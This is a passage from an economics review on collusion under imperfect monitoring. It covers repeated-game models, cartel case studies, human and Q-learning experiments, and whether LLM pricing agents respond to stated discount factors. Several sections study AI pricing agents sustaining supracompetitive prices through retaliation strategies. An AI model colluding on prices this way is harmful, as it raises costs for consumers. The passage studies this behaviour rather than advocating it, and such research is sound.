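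The same idea carries over to the logit market if a public alarm sometimes sounds by mistake. Let φ be the chance of a false alarm when nobody has cheated, ρ the chance of an alarm after an undercut, and T the length of the price war. While the firms are colluding, the arrangement is worth W more to each of them than permanent competition:

W = L + δ(1 − φ)W + φδ^(T+1)W

The first term is this period's extra profit. The second covers the case in which no alarm sounds, and the third the case in which the firms resume collusion after T periods of price war. An undercut raises the chance of an alarm from φ to ρ, so it doesn't pay if

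G ≤ δ(ρ − φ)(1 − δ^T)W

Suppose δ is 0.95, ρ is 50 percent and φ is 5 percent. Under grim trigger, undercutting is unprofitable, but the first false alarm ends collusion permanently, after 20 periods on average, so the firms keep only about half of the gain from collusion. A one-period price war is too short to deter cheating, because the right-hand side is 0.047 and G is 0.074. A two-period war deters cheating by raising the right-hand side to 0.087, and the firms keep 92 percent of the gain from collusion.

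In this case noise barely lowers the average price, because two patient firms would charge the monopoly price in about ten periods out of eleven and the Nash price in the rest. A researcher who looked only at the average would see a slightly less collusive market and miss the sudden price drops that distinguish this mechanism from others.

In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found that the best symmetric equilibria in Green and Porter's model need only two levels of output. Their method splits the value of an arrangement into today's profit and the future profit that follows each possible signal, which reduces the endless game to a family of one-period problems. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), they extended the method to repeated games in general and showed that some solutions are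 "bang-bang", meaning they use only extreme rewards and punishments.

Keppo and colleagues cite this work for their two-price assumption, but the assumption goes further than the result. Firms use only two output levels in the best symmetric equilibrium, but each firm remains free to choose any other, and an equilibrium has to make all of those alternatives unprofitable, including the best undercut to 1.66.

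With identical goods and a single market price, nobody can tell which firm overproduced, so the punishment falls on every firm. Levin explains that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals that can distinguish one player's deviation from another's. With such signals, patient firms can come close to full collusion by moving profit from the suspected cheater to its rival instead of destroying it in a price war. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, examined a class of markets where firms see each other's sales but not their prices. Firms in these markets can't sustain collusion by punishing every firm equally, but they can by making firms that exceed their sales quotas compensate the others.

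Repricing more often brings δ closer to 1, but it can also make collusion harder when firms' information is noisy. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* shows that if two firms sell identical goods, choose quantities and receive noisy information continuously, collusion is impossible once they can respond quickly. Intuitively, a firm that reacts every minute has only a minute's worth of evidence each time, and almost all of it is noise. The proof doesn't cover price competition between differentiated products, but it is a reason not to assume that faster repricing always makes collusion easier.

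### When each firm sees something different

In all of these models, both firms see the same signal, and Keppo and colleagues assume this too. When one seller detects an undercut, the bad signal becomes public and both firms start charging the Nash price in the same period. If a seller instead studies its own data in private, neither it nor its rival receives a public signal.

George Stigler's 1964 work on secret price cuts describes firms that can't see what their competitors charge. Each firm can see its own sales, and unexpectedly low sales may mean that a competitor has undercut it. Economists call this private monitoring, and it is much harder to analyse than a market where all firms see the same noisy signal.

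Suppose two firms are colluding and firm 2 has a bad month. If firm 2 believes that firm 1 is following the collusive strategy, it should blame weak demand. Firm 1 doesn't know about the bad month and will charge the high price again. If firm 2 now starts a price war, it gives up profits to punish cheating that probably never happened, so it would rather do nothing. But if it always does nothing, firm 1 can undercut it without being punished. A public signal that triggers the price war solves this problem because each firm knows that the other saw it and is about to cut its price, which makes cutting its own price the best reply.

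Most of the known solutions require the firms to talk. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, proved folk theorems for equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, turning their private signals into shared information.

Real cartels have done much the same. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, colluded in the early 1990s although buyers negotiated prices privately. Each company had a sales quota and sent its sales figures to an employee of one member, who prepared monthly scorecards for the others. A company that exceeded its quota had to buy product from those that had fallen short. This rule gave every company a reason to underreport its sales, and some did. Ajinomoto, one of the five members, hid 3,500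 tons from the cartel's auditors, but the agreement still largely worked.

Harrington and Skrzypacz model firms that report truthfully and charge collusive prices if total demand is not too volatile. They call collusion trivial in the case where everybody knows total demand. A false report would then make the reported figures add up to the wrong total, and the firms could respond with a common punishment even without knowing who had lied.

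None of this is tacit collusion, because it relies on reports and payments. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, cite several models in which communication can be necessary for collusion if firms monitor each other badly enough. Pricing agents that can't send messages and see only their own fluctuating sales should therefore find collusion harder than the 3.4 percent threshold suggests. That threshold assumes there are no false alarms or private signals.

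### Reading a rival's price from one's own sales

Private monitoring is difficult because sales are noisy, but in the standard experimental market the same two prices always produce the same sales. A firm that knows the demand formula can therefore work out its rival's price without seeing it.

Write x₁ for e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and x₂ for the same expression with p₂. Firm 1's share is

q₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1)

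Firm 1 knows its own price and therefore x₁, and it observes q₁. Solving for the only unknown gives

x₂ = x₁(1 − q₁)/q₁ − 1

and the rival's price is

p₂ = 2 − 0.25 × ln(x₂)

Suppose firm 1 charges 1.60 and sells to 40 percent of customers. Then x₁ is e^1.6, or 4.953, and x₂ is 4.953 × 0.6/0.4 − 1, or 6.43. The logarithm of 6.43 is 1.861, so the rival must have charged about 1.53.

If both firms know the formula, the theory predicts that hiding prices has no effect on collusion. Each firm can calculate the other's price exactly and knows that the other can do the same, so monitoring is as good as perfect.

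An LLM pricing agent doesn't know the formula, but it can still detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. If it keeps its price at 1.92 and its share falls from 36 to 22 percent, its rival must have cut its price, because nothing else in the market changes. The agent can't calculate that the rival went to 1.66, but grim trigger doesn't require that. The inference is harder for an agent that keeps changing its own price, because it has to separate the effect of its own change from the effect of its rival's. The agent also has to know, or guess, that demand is stable.

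Keppo and colleagues treat an agent that sees no rival prices as a firm with a low ρ. This is an assumption about how well the agent reasons from its own sales, which contain the missing information. If hiding rival prices lowers prices in an experiment, the agent probably didn't infer its rival's prices from its sales, or its rival expected it not to. Sellers who reasoned perfectly and knew the formula linking prices to sales would have kept colluding.

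ρ would be a more natural description if the market had random demand. Small price cuts would then be the hardest to notice, but they also earn the cheater less. If one firm cut its price by 5 cents from the monopoly level, the other's sales would fall by about 7 percent, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The cheater would gain 0.023 per period, and at a δ of 0.95, a 1.1 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

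### Hidden costs, demand and patience

Firms that see each other's prices perfectly may still not know the reasons behind them, and the best-studied case is when firms don't know each other's costs. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) analyses firms whose costs change at random every period and are visible only to themselves. A cartel earns the most when the firm with the lowest cost serves the market, but high-cost firms then lose sales, so they are tempted to claim low costs. The most profitable schemes compensate firms that admit to high costs with a larger expected market share later. If costs can take only discrete values, sufficiently patient firms can earn as much as they would if they knew each other's costs.

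This works less well when costs hardly change, since a firm that is always expensive would keep asking for compensation. Athey and Bagwell later found that if each firm's cost never changes, the firms are patient enough, and the spread of costs meets certain conditions, the best scheme is for all firms to charge the same price and split the market equally, whatever their costs. Hidden costs then lead to rigid prices and inefficient production, but prices can stay well above the competitive level. This prediction doesn't apply to experiments in which every seller has a constant unit cost of 1.

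A firm may instead know more than its rival about demand. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner proposed in 1990 that the better-informed firm can act as a price leader. It announces its price first and the other firm matches it, so the follower benefits from the leader's knowledge. In their account, unequal information need not prevent collusion.

That arrangement depends on the leader moving first. When firms set prices simultaneously, the less informed firm can easily misread its rival's price. In Rotemberg and Saloner's (1986) model, a colluding firm may cut its price without cheating. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is temporarily high, because the immediate gain is large compared with the future losses, so firms of middling patience agree on lower prices in booms to reduce the temptation. This requires both firms to know that there is a boom. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion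 under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated two pricing programs that learn by trial and error and let only one of them see demand. The uninformed program responded to its rival's lower boom prices as if they were cheating, and the resulting price wars left prices low whether demand was high or low.

The previous models of unequal discount factors assume that each firm knows the other's, but managers don't disclose theirs. Harrington and Zhao (2012) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player's discount factor is private. According to *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2022), Harrington and Zhao found that the longer the players take to start cooperating, the less likely they are ever to do so. A firm that raises its price first signals that it is willing to collude, but it risks losing sales to a rival that doesn't follow, and each failed attempt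 makes the rival look less patient.

Parilina and Tampieri add changing market conditions. Their players earn 1 each when both cooperate and 0 when neither does. A player who cheats on a cooperating rival gains an extra g, which is small in quiet periods and large in booms. Quiet periods occur with probability p. A player will cooperate all the time only if its discount factor is at least

g(boom) / (1 + g(boom))

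and will cooperate only in quiet periods if its discount factor is lower than this but at least

g(quiet) / (p + g(quiet))

For instance, if g is 1 in booms and 0.5 in quiet periods, and 80 percent of periods are quiet, the thresholds are 0.50 and 0.38. A firm with a δ of 0.45 is then "mildly patient". In quiet periods it behaves exactly like a patient firm, because a rival that mistakes it for one will also cooperate in the next boom, when the mildly patient firm plans to cheat. A patient firm can anticipate this. A firm's strong belief that its rival is patient can therefore delay or prevent full collusion, because that belief makes the deception profitable.

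These models also matter for the experiments on unequal patience. Keppo and colleagues' prompt gives each agent its own discount factor but not its rival's, so a patient agent has to infer from prices alone whether its rival is also patient. Their experiment therefore combines unequal patience with hidden patience, while their theory covers only unequal patience. When patience is hidden, even two patient agents might fail to collude if both start cautiously, and a patient agent might keep charging a high price for some time before it recognises that its rival is myopic.

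### When less information helps a cartel

So far, firms that know less have usually found collusion harder. Sugaya and Wolitzky noticed, however, that several real cartels deliberately limited what their members knew about each other. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that everyone learned only the total. Producers of plasterboard and copper plumbing tubes sent their figures to an intermediary who returned only aggregates. These cartels were secret and plainly illegal, so they can't have withheld individual figures to comply with the law.

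Sugaya and Wolitzky identify three effects of better information. It makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel adjust its prices to market conditions, but it also helps a firm choose the best time and way to cheat. They illustrate the last effect with two sellers who each take a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a weather forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever will sell that day, and competition eliminates their profit.

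Their main result concerns firms that divide the market by territory, so that each sells only at home. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its home market, and it doesn't need foreign data to set its own price. Better information about other territories therefore only helps it plan a profitable invasion, so the more precisely firms observe each other, the more patient they must be to sustain the arrangement.

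The effect can be large. In one of their examples, demand in each territory is either high or low and tends to persist. With a foreign cost of 1, demand levels of 3 and 4, and a 90 percent chance that demand stays the same, their formulas imply that a cheater who has seen everyone's prices and sales expects to earn an average of 1.35 per foreign territory. A cheater who knows only total industry sales can't match its price to local demand, so it expects 1.07. Full information therefore makes cheating in foreign territories about 26 percent more profitable.

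The result contrasts with one that Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 for public signals. If everyone sees the same signal and acts only on what everyone sees, a more precise signal can never shrink the set of profits that firms can sustain, because they could agree to ignore the added precision. Firms with private signals can't do this, since nobody can force a firm to ignore what it alone has seen. Sugaya and Wolitzky construct an example in which costs and demand never change and transparency still hurts the cartel. The collusive plan in that example makes cheating more tempting in some periods than in others, and a detailed history shows each firm which periods those are.

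The conventional prediction that transparency helps collusion still holds for the market in Keppo and colleagues' formal model. Sugaya and Wolitzky report, as a separate result of their own, that full transparency is best for collusion when firms with differentiated products and linear demand compete on price. The experiments use logit demand, which this result doesn't cover, but a firm that wants to cheat has little to learn in them, because costs and demand are constant and, once prices have settled, it can predict its rival's next price from the last one. Hiding prices in the experiments should weaken collusion if the agents can't interpret their own sales and leave it unchanged if they can. In a market where local demand shifts, hiding prices could raise them.

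## How the theory has fared with people and with learning algorithms

Economists have tested repeated-game theory on people since the 1970s and, more recently, on simple programs that learn to set prices by trial and error. If a prediction fails in the same way for people, simpler programs and LLM pricing agents, the fault probably lies with the prediction and not with language models.

Most of the human experiments use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Keppo and colleagues' two-price market. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Experimenters usually give the players a discount factor by randomly deciding after each round whether the game continues. If it continues with probability 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, so δ is 0.9.

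### Patience and cooperation in people

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. They found that people cooperate more when δ is higher, but that the effect is small until they have some practice. For one typical set of payoffs, they estimate that as δ rises from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rises from 49 to 62 percent among people playing their first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 percent among people playing their fifteenth, each time with a new partner. An LLM pricing agent in the standard design plays one long game against one rival, so the small effect on beginners may be the fairer comparison.

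The critical discount factor predicts only part of this behaviour. Rescale the payoffs so that each player earns 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the abandoned cooperator loses ℓ. By the grim-trigger calculation, cooperation can be an equilibrium if

δ ≥ g / (1 + g)

In their seventh game, 14 percent of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below this threshold and 49 percent when it was above. As the theory predicts, cooperation mostly died out below the threshold. But above it about half of the players still defected, and the cooperation rate varied greatly between experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that this contradicts the common assumption in economics that firms will collude whenever they can.

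### The risk of cooperating first

The threshold doesn't contain ℓ, the loss from cooperating with somebody who defects, because it is calculated as if each player were certain the other will cooperate. Real players aren't certain, and a player who fears defection will care a great deal about ℓ.

Suppose a player believes that the other will play grim trigger with probability x and will otherwise always defect. Playing grim trigger earns 1 in every round against a cooperator and costs ℓ once against a defector, so it is worth

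x / (1 − δ) − (1 − x)ℓ

Always defecting earns 1 + g once against a cooperator and nothing otherwise, so it is worth x(1 + g). Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the least confidence in the other player that makes cooperating worthwhile:

x* = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)]

Economists call x* the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. If x* is small, a player should cooperate even with a partner who will probably defect, but if it is close to 1, the player should cooperate only when almost sure that the partner will too.

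Two of the pooled experiments had the same δ of 0.875. In one, g and ℓ were both 1/3, which gives a critical discount factor of 0.25. In the other, g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5, which gives 0.33. Both games were far above the threshold, so the standard theory treats them as nearly alike. But x* is 0.05 in one and 0.35 in the other:

0.125 × 0.333 / (1 − 0.125 × 1) = 0.05

0.125 × 3.5 / (1 + 0.125 × 2) = 0.35

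By the seventh game, 86 percent of players cooperated in the first round of the low-risk game, compared with about a third in the riskier game.

The pooled data show the same pattern. When x* is above one half, cooperation is about as rare as in single-round games, even if δ is above the critical value. Below one half, cooperation rises as x* falls, but it reaches high rates only when x* is very small. However, x* does not fully explain cooperation, since in some games with x* below one half, most people defected.

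The measure can be applied to the logit duopoly if each firm chooses between playing grim trigger at the monopoly price of 1.92 and charging the Nash price of 1.47 in every period. The demand formula then gives g = 0.27 and ℓ = 0.92. The table is an original calculation from these values.

| Discount factor | Confidence that a firm needs in its rival (x*) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 31% |
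| 0.50 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 85% |
| 0.21 (critical value with two prices) | 100% |

When an experiment lowers δ from 0.95 to 0.50, the monopoly price stays sustainable, but the confidence a firm needs that its rival will cooperate rises from 5 to 56 percent. Among people, cooperation is rare when the required confidence is that high, so a gradual decline in prices would roughly match human behavior.

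The number of players also affects cooperation for reasons that the critical discount factor does not capture. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied group size while adjusting the payoffs to keep the critical discount factor constant, and cooperation still fell as groups grew.

Most human cooperation in these games seems to rest on a threat, as the theory assumes. Researchers have estimated people's strategies from their choices or asked for them directly, and have found that very few people cooperate unconditionally. In 15 of the 17 experimental treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, three strategies make up the majority: always defecting, grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

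### From two choices to a market

Coordination is easy in a prisoner's dilemma because there is only one way to cooperate. Sellers in a market have to find a collusive price or output among many, and people are much worse at this. Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz (2017), in *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms*, had students choose output in markets where a joint monopoly would produce 42 units and one-shot competitors 56. Pairs who could choose from a continuous range of outputs produced 54.6 units on average without discounting. They produced 54.9 when the value of profits fell by 10 percent each period, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

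This is weak evidence against the theory. By the formula that Feinberg and colleagues use, two firms could sustain full collusion at any discount rate up to 89 percent, and the rate in the experiment was only 11 percent, so the theory didn't require a difference. The low level of collusion is stronger evidence, since the students had a strong incentive to collude but got only about a tenth of the way from the competitive output to the monopoly one. But their markets lasted only 7 to 12 periods, which left little time to find a common plan.

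How an experimenter creates a discount factor also affects behaviour. A 10 percent chance that the game ends and a 10 percent cut in the next round's payoffs are equivalent in theory. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) compared the two methods in experiments with people, and Feinberg and colleagues report that the cut in payoffs reduced cooperation more.

Few experiments, if any, pair people of unequal patience, partly because experimenters usually end the game at random. The game ends for both players at once, so both must have the same δ. To give them different δs, an experimenter would have to shrink their payoffs at different rates instead.

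The nearest substitute is an experiment with unequal payoffs. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, combined a high-paying and a low-paying version of the game, so that one player in each pair could earn more than the other. Over 40 periods with the same partner, the unequal pairs cooperated less, and long runs of mutual cooperation almost disappeared. The player with the lower payoffs was more likely to defect after both had cooperated, while the one with the higher payoffs more often tried to start cooperation. Envy or a sense of unfairness could explain the low earner's behaviour, and neither has anything to do with δ, so the low earner can't simply be treated as the impatient firm.

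### What people do when they can't see clearly

Theory predicts that collusion is hardest when each player has only a private, noisy signal of what the other did. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested this with 206 people at New York University in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. In one group, players saw each other's actual choices. In the other two, they saw signals of those choices that were wrong 10 percent of the time. With public monitoring, both players saw both signals, and with private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the other. They kept expected payoffs identical across groups and added the same randomness to payoffs in the group with perfect information, so only the monitoring differed.

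| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy, public | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy, private | 61% | 46% |

These rates come from the last four games of each session, when the players had experience. People with private signals cooperated as much as people with perfect information, and people with public noise cooperated significantly more over all rounds than people with perfect information. If worse monitoring reduces cooperation, as the theory predicts, public noise should have lowered it. However, the payoffs favored cooperation. By the formula for x*, a player with perfect information needed only 4 percent confidence in the other player, and less favorable payoffs might have given a different result. In other experiments that Aoyagi and colleagues review, a little noise raised cooperation in one case and lowered it in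 another.

People coped with the noise by changing their strategies. With public signals, two players using grim trigger would have earned only 37 percent of the gain from full cooperation because of false alarms. Instead, the main cooperative strategies in both noisy groups tolerated a single bad signal, while none of those in the group with perfect information did.

A finer test of the mechanism went against the theory. In one of the simplest equilibria known for private monitoring, each player randomises in such a way that the other is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. For this to work, a player who has just seen a good signal must be more likely to cooperate than one who has just seen a bad signal, by a margin of

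g / [δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)]

where ε is the chance that a signal is wrong. With the experiment's g of 0.357, the margin is 0.37 when ε is 0.1 and 0.29 when signals are perfect. Players should therefore react more strongly to less reliable signals, because each signal says less about what the other player did and so must carry a heavier penalty. People did the opposite and reacted most strongly when the information was perfect. That is common sense, but it isn't this equilibrium.

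Both players in each pair always had equally good information, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one player sees more than the other. After each game, they also saw the full history of both players' choices, something firms rarely see.

### Q-learning and patience

A Q-learning program learns by trial and error how much each possible price will earn in the long run. It keeps a table with an estimate for every price in every situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random. After each period, it moves the estimate for the price it chose in that situation towards the profit it just earned plus δ times the highest estimate for the next situation.

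Because the discount factor is part of the program's arithmetic, Q-learning is a cleaner test of patience than a number in a prompt. Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs compete in the logit duopoly, with 15 possible prices and a memory of one period. A session typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, whereas a standard LLM run lasts 300. When both programs had a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the collusion index (Δ) averaged about 0.85.

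As Calvano and colleagues lowered the common δ, Δ fell smoothly, to 0.16 at a δ of 0.35. Even 0.16 may overstate the collusion, since Δ would be about 0.12 if the programs settled on the lowest available price above the Nash price. The theory predicts that Δ will fall, but not to so low a level, because at a δ of 0.35 grim trigger can still sustain prices above 1.84, where Δ would exceed 0.95. The decline also began well before δ fell to the critical value of 0.39. In both respects the programs resemble people, who also stop cooperating long before cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

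As δ fell further, Δ rose slightly, which no theory of collusion predicts. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this rise is a side effect of the method. A lower δ gives recent profits more weight in the table, so the estimates fluctuate more and the program learns less well.

To find out what held prices up, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond. In one example, after a cut from 1.78, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and both prices then climbed back over five to seven periods. Cheating cost the program 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits in this example, and the punishment made the best one-period undercut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The programs never learned grim trigger. Programs that experiment at random will eventually cut prices by accident, and a permanent punishment would then keep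 both at low prices.

### Q-learning with noise, demand shocks and unequal memory

Q-learning also fits the best-known prediction about noisy monitoring. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) adapts Green and Porter's market, in which a low price may mean either cheating or weak demand. Given enough time to learn, the programs colluded, and both deviations and bad demand shocks set off temporary price wars that were harshest at the start and then faded. This pattern, which nobody had programmed, matches the theory's mechanism as well as the direction of its prediction.

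Observable changes in demand provide another fairly strict test, because the theory predicts a pattern in prices over time as well as a high average. Ye found that when two Q-learning programs both observe demand and δ is low, they charge less in booms and more in downturns, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts, and still earn supracompetitive profits. The pattern requires them to remember past prices. It is hard to see why programs that had merely failed to learn would lower their prices when demand is highest.

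Unequal memory stabilised collusion in one set of simulations, which fits the theory less well. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda reanalysed simulations designed with Zawisza in 2026. Two sellers of identical goods take turns choosing among seven prices, and both have a δ of 0.95. When both remember only the rival's last price, many runs end in cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. Siegieda then gave one seller either no memory or a memory of two periods. Both changes reduced or eliminated the cycles and made fixed prices more common.

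By the logic of grim trigger, a seller without memory should be easy to exploit, because it can't see that its rival has undercut it and so can't retaliate. One possible explanation is that the table of estimates acts as a memory. If a rival takes all the customers, the estimate for the current price drops with every period of lost sales until another price has a higher estimate, and the program switches to that price. The rival then faces slow retaliation, even though the program remembers no prices. If this is right, cutting off an agent's view of past prices is a much weaker treatment than it seems, as long as the agent still learns from its own profits.

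### Strategy or poor exploration?

One objection to all of these results is that high prices may show only that the programs explored too little. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) summarise the dispute in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Abada and colleagues argued in 2024 that insufficient exploration was a major cause of Calvano and colleagues' result, and Asker and colleagues found in 2022 that prices depend heavily on how the programs learn.

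It is easy to construct a market in which this happens. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who estimate demand from past sales and then charge whatever maximises current revenue. They put no weight on the future, so they can't be colluding. Take two sellers without costs, each facing the demand

q₁ = 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂

on average. The one-shot Nash price is 2.5 / 1.6, or 1.56, and the joint-monopoly price is 2.5 / 1.2, or 2.08. Now suppose that seller 1 ignores its rival's price, and that the two prices happen to have moved up and down together. Whenever seller 1 raised its price by 1, its sales fell by only 0.6, because the rival's increase sent some customers back. Seller 1 concludes that demand is 2.5 − 0.6p₁ and charges 2.5 / 1.2, which is exactly the monopoly price. If each seller instead varies its price independently, the estimated slope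 is the true one, and prices move towards 1.56.

Wu and Zeevi prove a general version. When all sellers ignore their rivals' prices and their experiments fade out too quickly, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range, sometimes close to the monopoly level. Prices converge to the competitive outcome if the sellers keep experimenting or if at least one of them takes rivals' prices into account. Hiding rivals' prices can therefore raise prices, because the sellers misjudge demand, whereas in monitoring theory the effect of information is the reverse.

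This objection may not explain the Q-learning results. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Collusion* that it applies to programs that explore mechanically, while programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their original simulations support them on several points. Within the range they tried, Δ tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot, although too much exploration eventually lowered it. In about half of the sessions of their main experiment, each program had found its best reply to the other's strategy, and the average loss from failing to do so was only 0.2 percent. When they removed the programs' memory or set δ to 0, so that punishment could not work, the collusion largely disappeared.

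The forced price cuts remain the strongest evidence, since a program that had failed to find a profitable undercut would not be expected to retaliate against one. Still, the result may not extend far beyond Q-learning. Deng and colleagues compared Q-learning with more advanced methods that replace the table with a neural network, and these generally settled closer to the Nash price. When they put new neural-network programs up against Q-learning programs that had already finished training, the new programs quickly earned more.

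## What a discount factor means to a language model

Unlike a Q-learning program, an LLM pricing agent has no built-in step that multiplies future profit by δ. Its δ is a number or phrase in a prompt, and nothing in the experiments makes later profit worth less. The model therefore loses nothing by ignoring δ, whereas people who ignore it in a laboratory game earn less money.

An experiment that changes the discount factor tests the theory of patience only if the model then behaves like a firm that weights the future differently. This is hard to establish, partly because researchers use "patience" to mean several things.

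### Four meanings of patience

The stated discount factor is the one given in the prompt. The stated horizon is the period over which the agent is instructed to maximise profit, such as "the long run" or "the next 20 periods". The continuation probability is the chance that the game continues after each round. Revealed patience is the degree of patience an observer infers from the model's choices. A model that would give up $100 today for $110 in a year, but not for $109, behaves as if it discounted the future at about 10 percent a year.

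An experimenter can set the discount factor, horizon or continuation probability in the prompt, but can't directly set revealed patience, which may not match anything in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues treat the discount factor and the horizon as the same thing. They give their patient and myopic agents δ values of 0.95 and 0, call this the "optimization horizon", and say the myopic agent is instructed to maximise only immediate profit.

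For a firm that calculates, this makes no difference. In the logit duopoly with grim trigger, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 values keeping to the monopoly price at 6.75 and undercutting it at 4.65. If every period's profit counts equally but the market has a 5 percent chance of closing after each one, expected profits are the same, since a random ending works as a discount factor. Now suppose the prompt instead asks the agent in every period to maximise its total profit over that period and the next 19. It earns 0.3375 per period if it keeps to the price, or 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every later period if it undercuts:

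keep: 20 × 0.3375 = 6.75

undercut: 0.4117 + 19 × 0.2229 = 4.65

In this comparison, a discount factor of δ corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − δ) periods. The critical value of 0.39 gives a horizon of 1.65 periods, so an agent that considered only the current period and the next would keep to the monopoly price.

A 20-period horizon matches a discount factor only if the horizon moves forward with the agent. If the market closes permanently after 20 periods, the totals at the start are the same, but no agent has a reason to hold the price in period 20, so by backward induction the theory predicts a price of 1.47 throughout. The match also depends on grim trigger. After a temporary price war, a moving horizon and a discount factor can give slightly different totals, because the horizon gives its last period the same weight as its first.

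### Discounting or responding to a cue

A language model might not do any of this arithmetic. Keppo and colleagues note that LLMs' training data include textbook treatments of oligopoly. A model could have learned from these texts to associate high discount factors with cooperation and "immediate profit" with aggressive pricing. Prices would then be higher at a δ of 0.95 than at a δ of 0, even if the model never weighed future profits against present ones. An experiment with only these two values can't show whether the model did the calculation or relied on the association. Keppo and colleagues report that outcomes vary monotonically with δ, but they tested only these two values, and any two different results form a monotone pattern.

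Better evidence would start with behaviour that shifts gradually across several values of δ. This test is fairly weak, because a model could produce the same pattern by associating 0.7 with moderate patience. A shift near the critical discount factor, which is 0.39 for the monopoly price in the logit duopoly, would be stronger evidence.

The critical value should also change with the payoffs, so the same δ can lead to cooperation in one game and defection in another. A mere association between low numbers and impatience would not produce this. And a model that discounts should behave the same way under equivalent wordings, such as a δ of 0.95 and a 5 percent chance of closure.

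A model that fails one of these tests may still be discounting future payoffs, because the theory allows players to defect at any δ and people don't switch sharply at the critical value either. Steady cooperation well below the critical value is harder to reconcile with discounting.

### Patience in choices about money

Researchers can measure a model's revealed patience by offering it a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats the value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight λ(t) that depends on the delay t. To describe a model's patience, researchers have to estimate λ from many choices and check whether it is stable across contexts. If λ changes with context, it makes little sense to speak of the model's discount factor.

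The evidence for a stable pattern of discounting is poor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one of about $25, $55 or $85. A model that discounts future rewards should become more willing to wait as the extra reward grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not behave this way.

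*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier payment that shrank step by step from 20 cents to 13. Asked how it had decided, the model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated where a typical person would switch. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but if the model was imitating people, its choices could look impatient without any weighting of the future.

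The study closest to pricing is the patience test in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of economic tasks for LLM agents. It estimated the yearly interest rate that best explained the choices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and separately measured how much each model colluded in a pricing game. The more patient models tended to collude more, as the theory would suggest. With only three models, two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six, and Fish and colleagues warn that the comparison has little statistical power. The models also differ in many ways besides patience, whereas the theory concerns what happens when one firm's δ changes and everything else stays fixed.

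All of these choices involve dollars and dates, whereas pricing prompts measure time in rounds. How a model trades off money over a year doesn't determine how it will value the next round of a game, or show whether a stated δ of 0.95 would override its existing tendencies.

### Changing the chance that the game continues

Repeated prisoner's dilemmas come closer to the pricing problem, because the prompt gives the model a rule for whether the game continues, and theory implies when that rule can support cooperation. In the most recent experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played against GPT-5.2 with a continuation probability of 0.8. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first. This fits the theory, since the critical continuation probability for the game's payoffs was 0.35. But the experiment never varied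 the continuation probability, and GPT-5.2 might have cooperated just as readily at 0.2.

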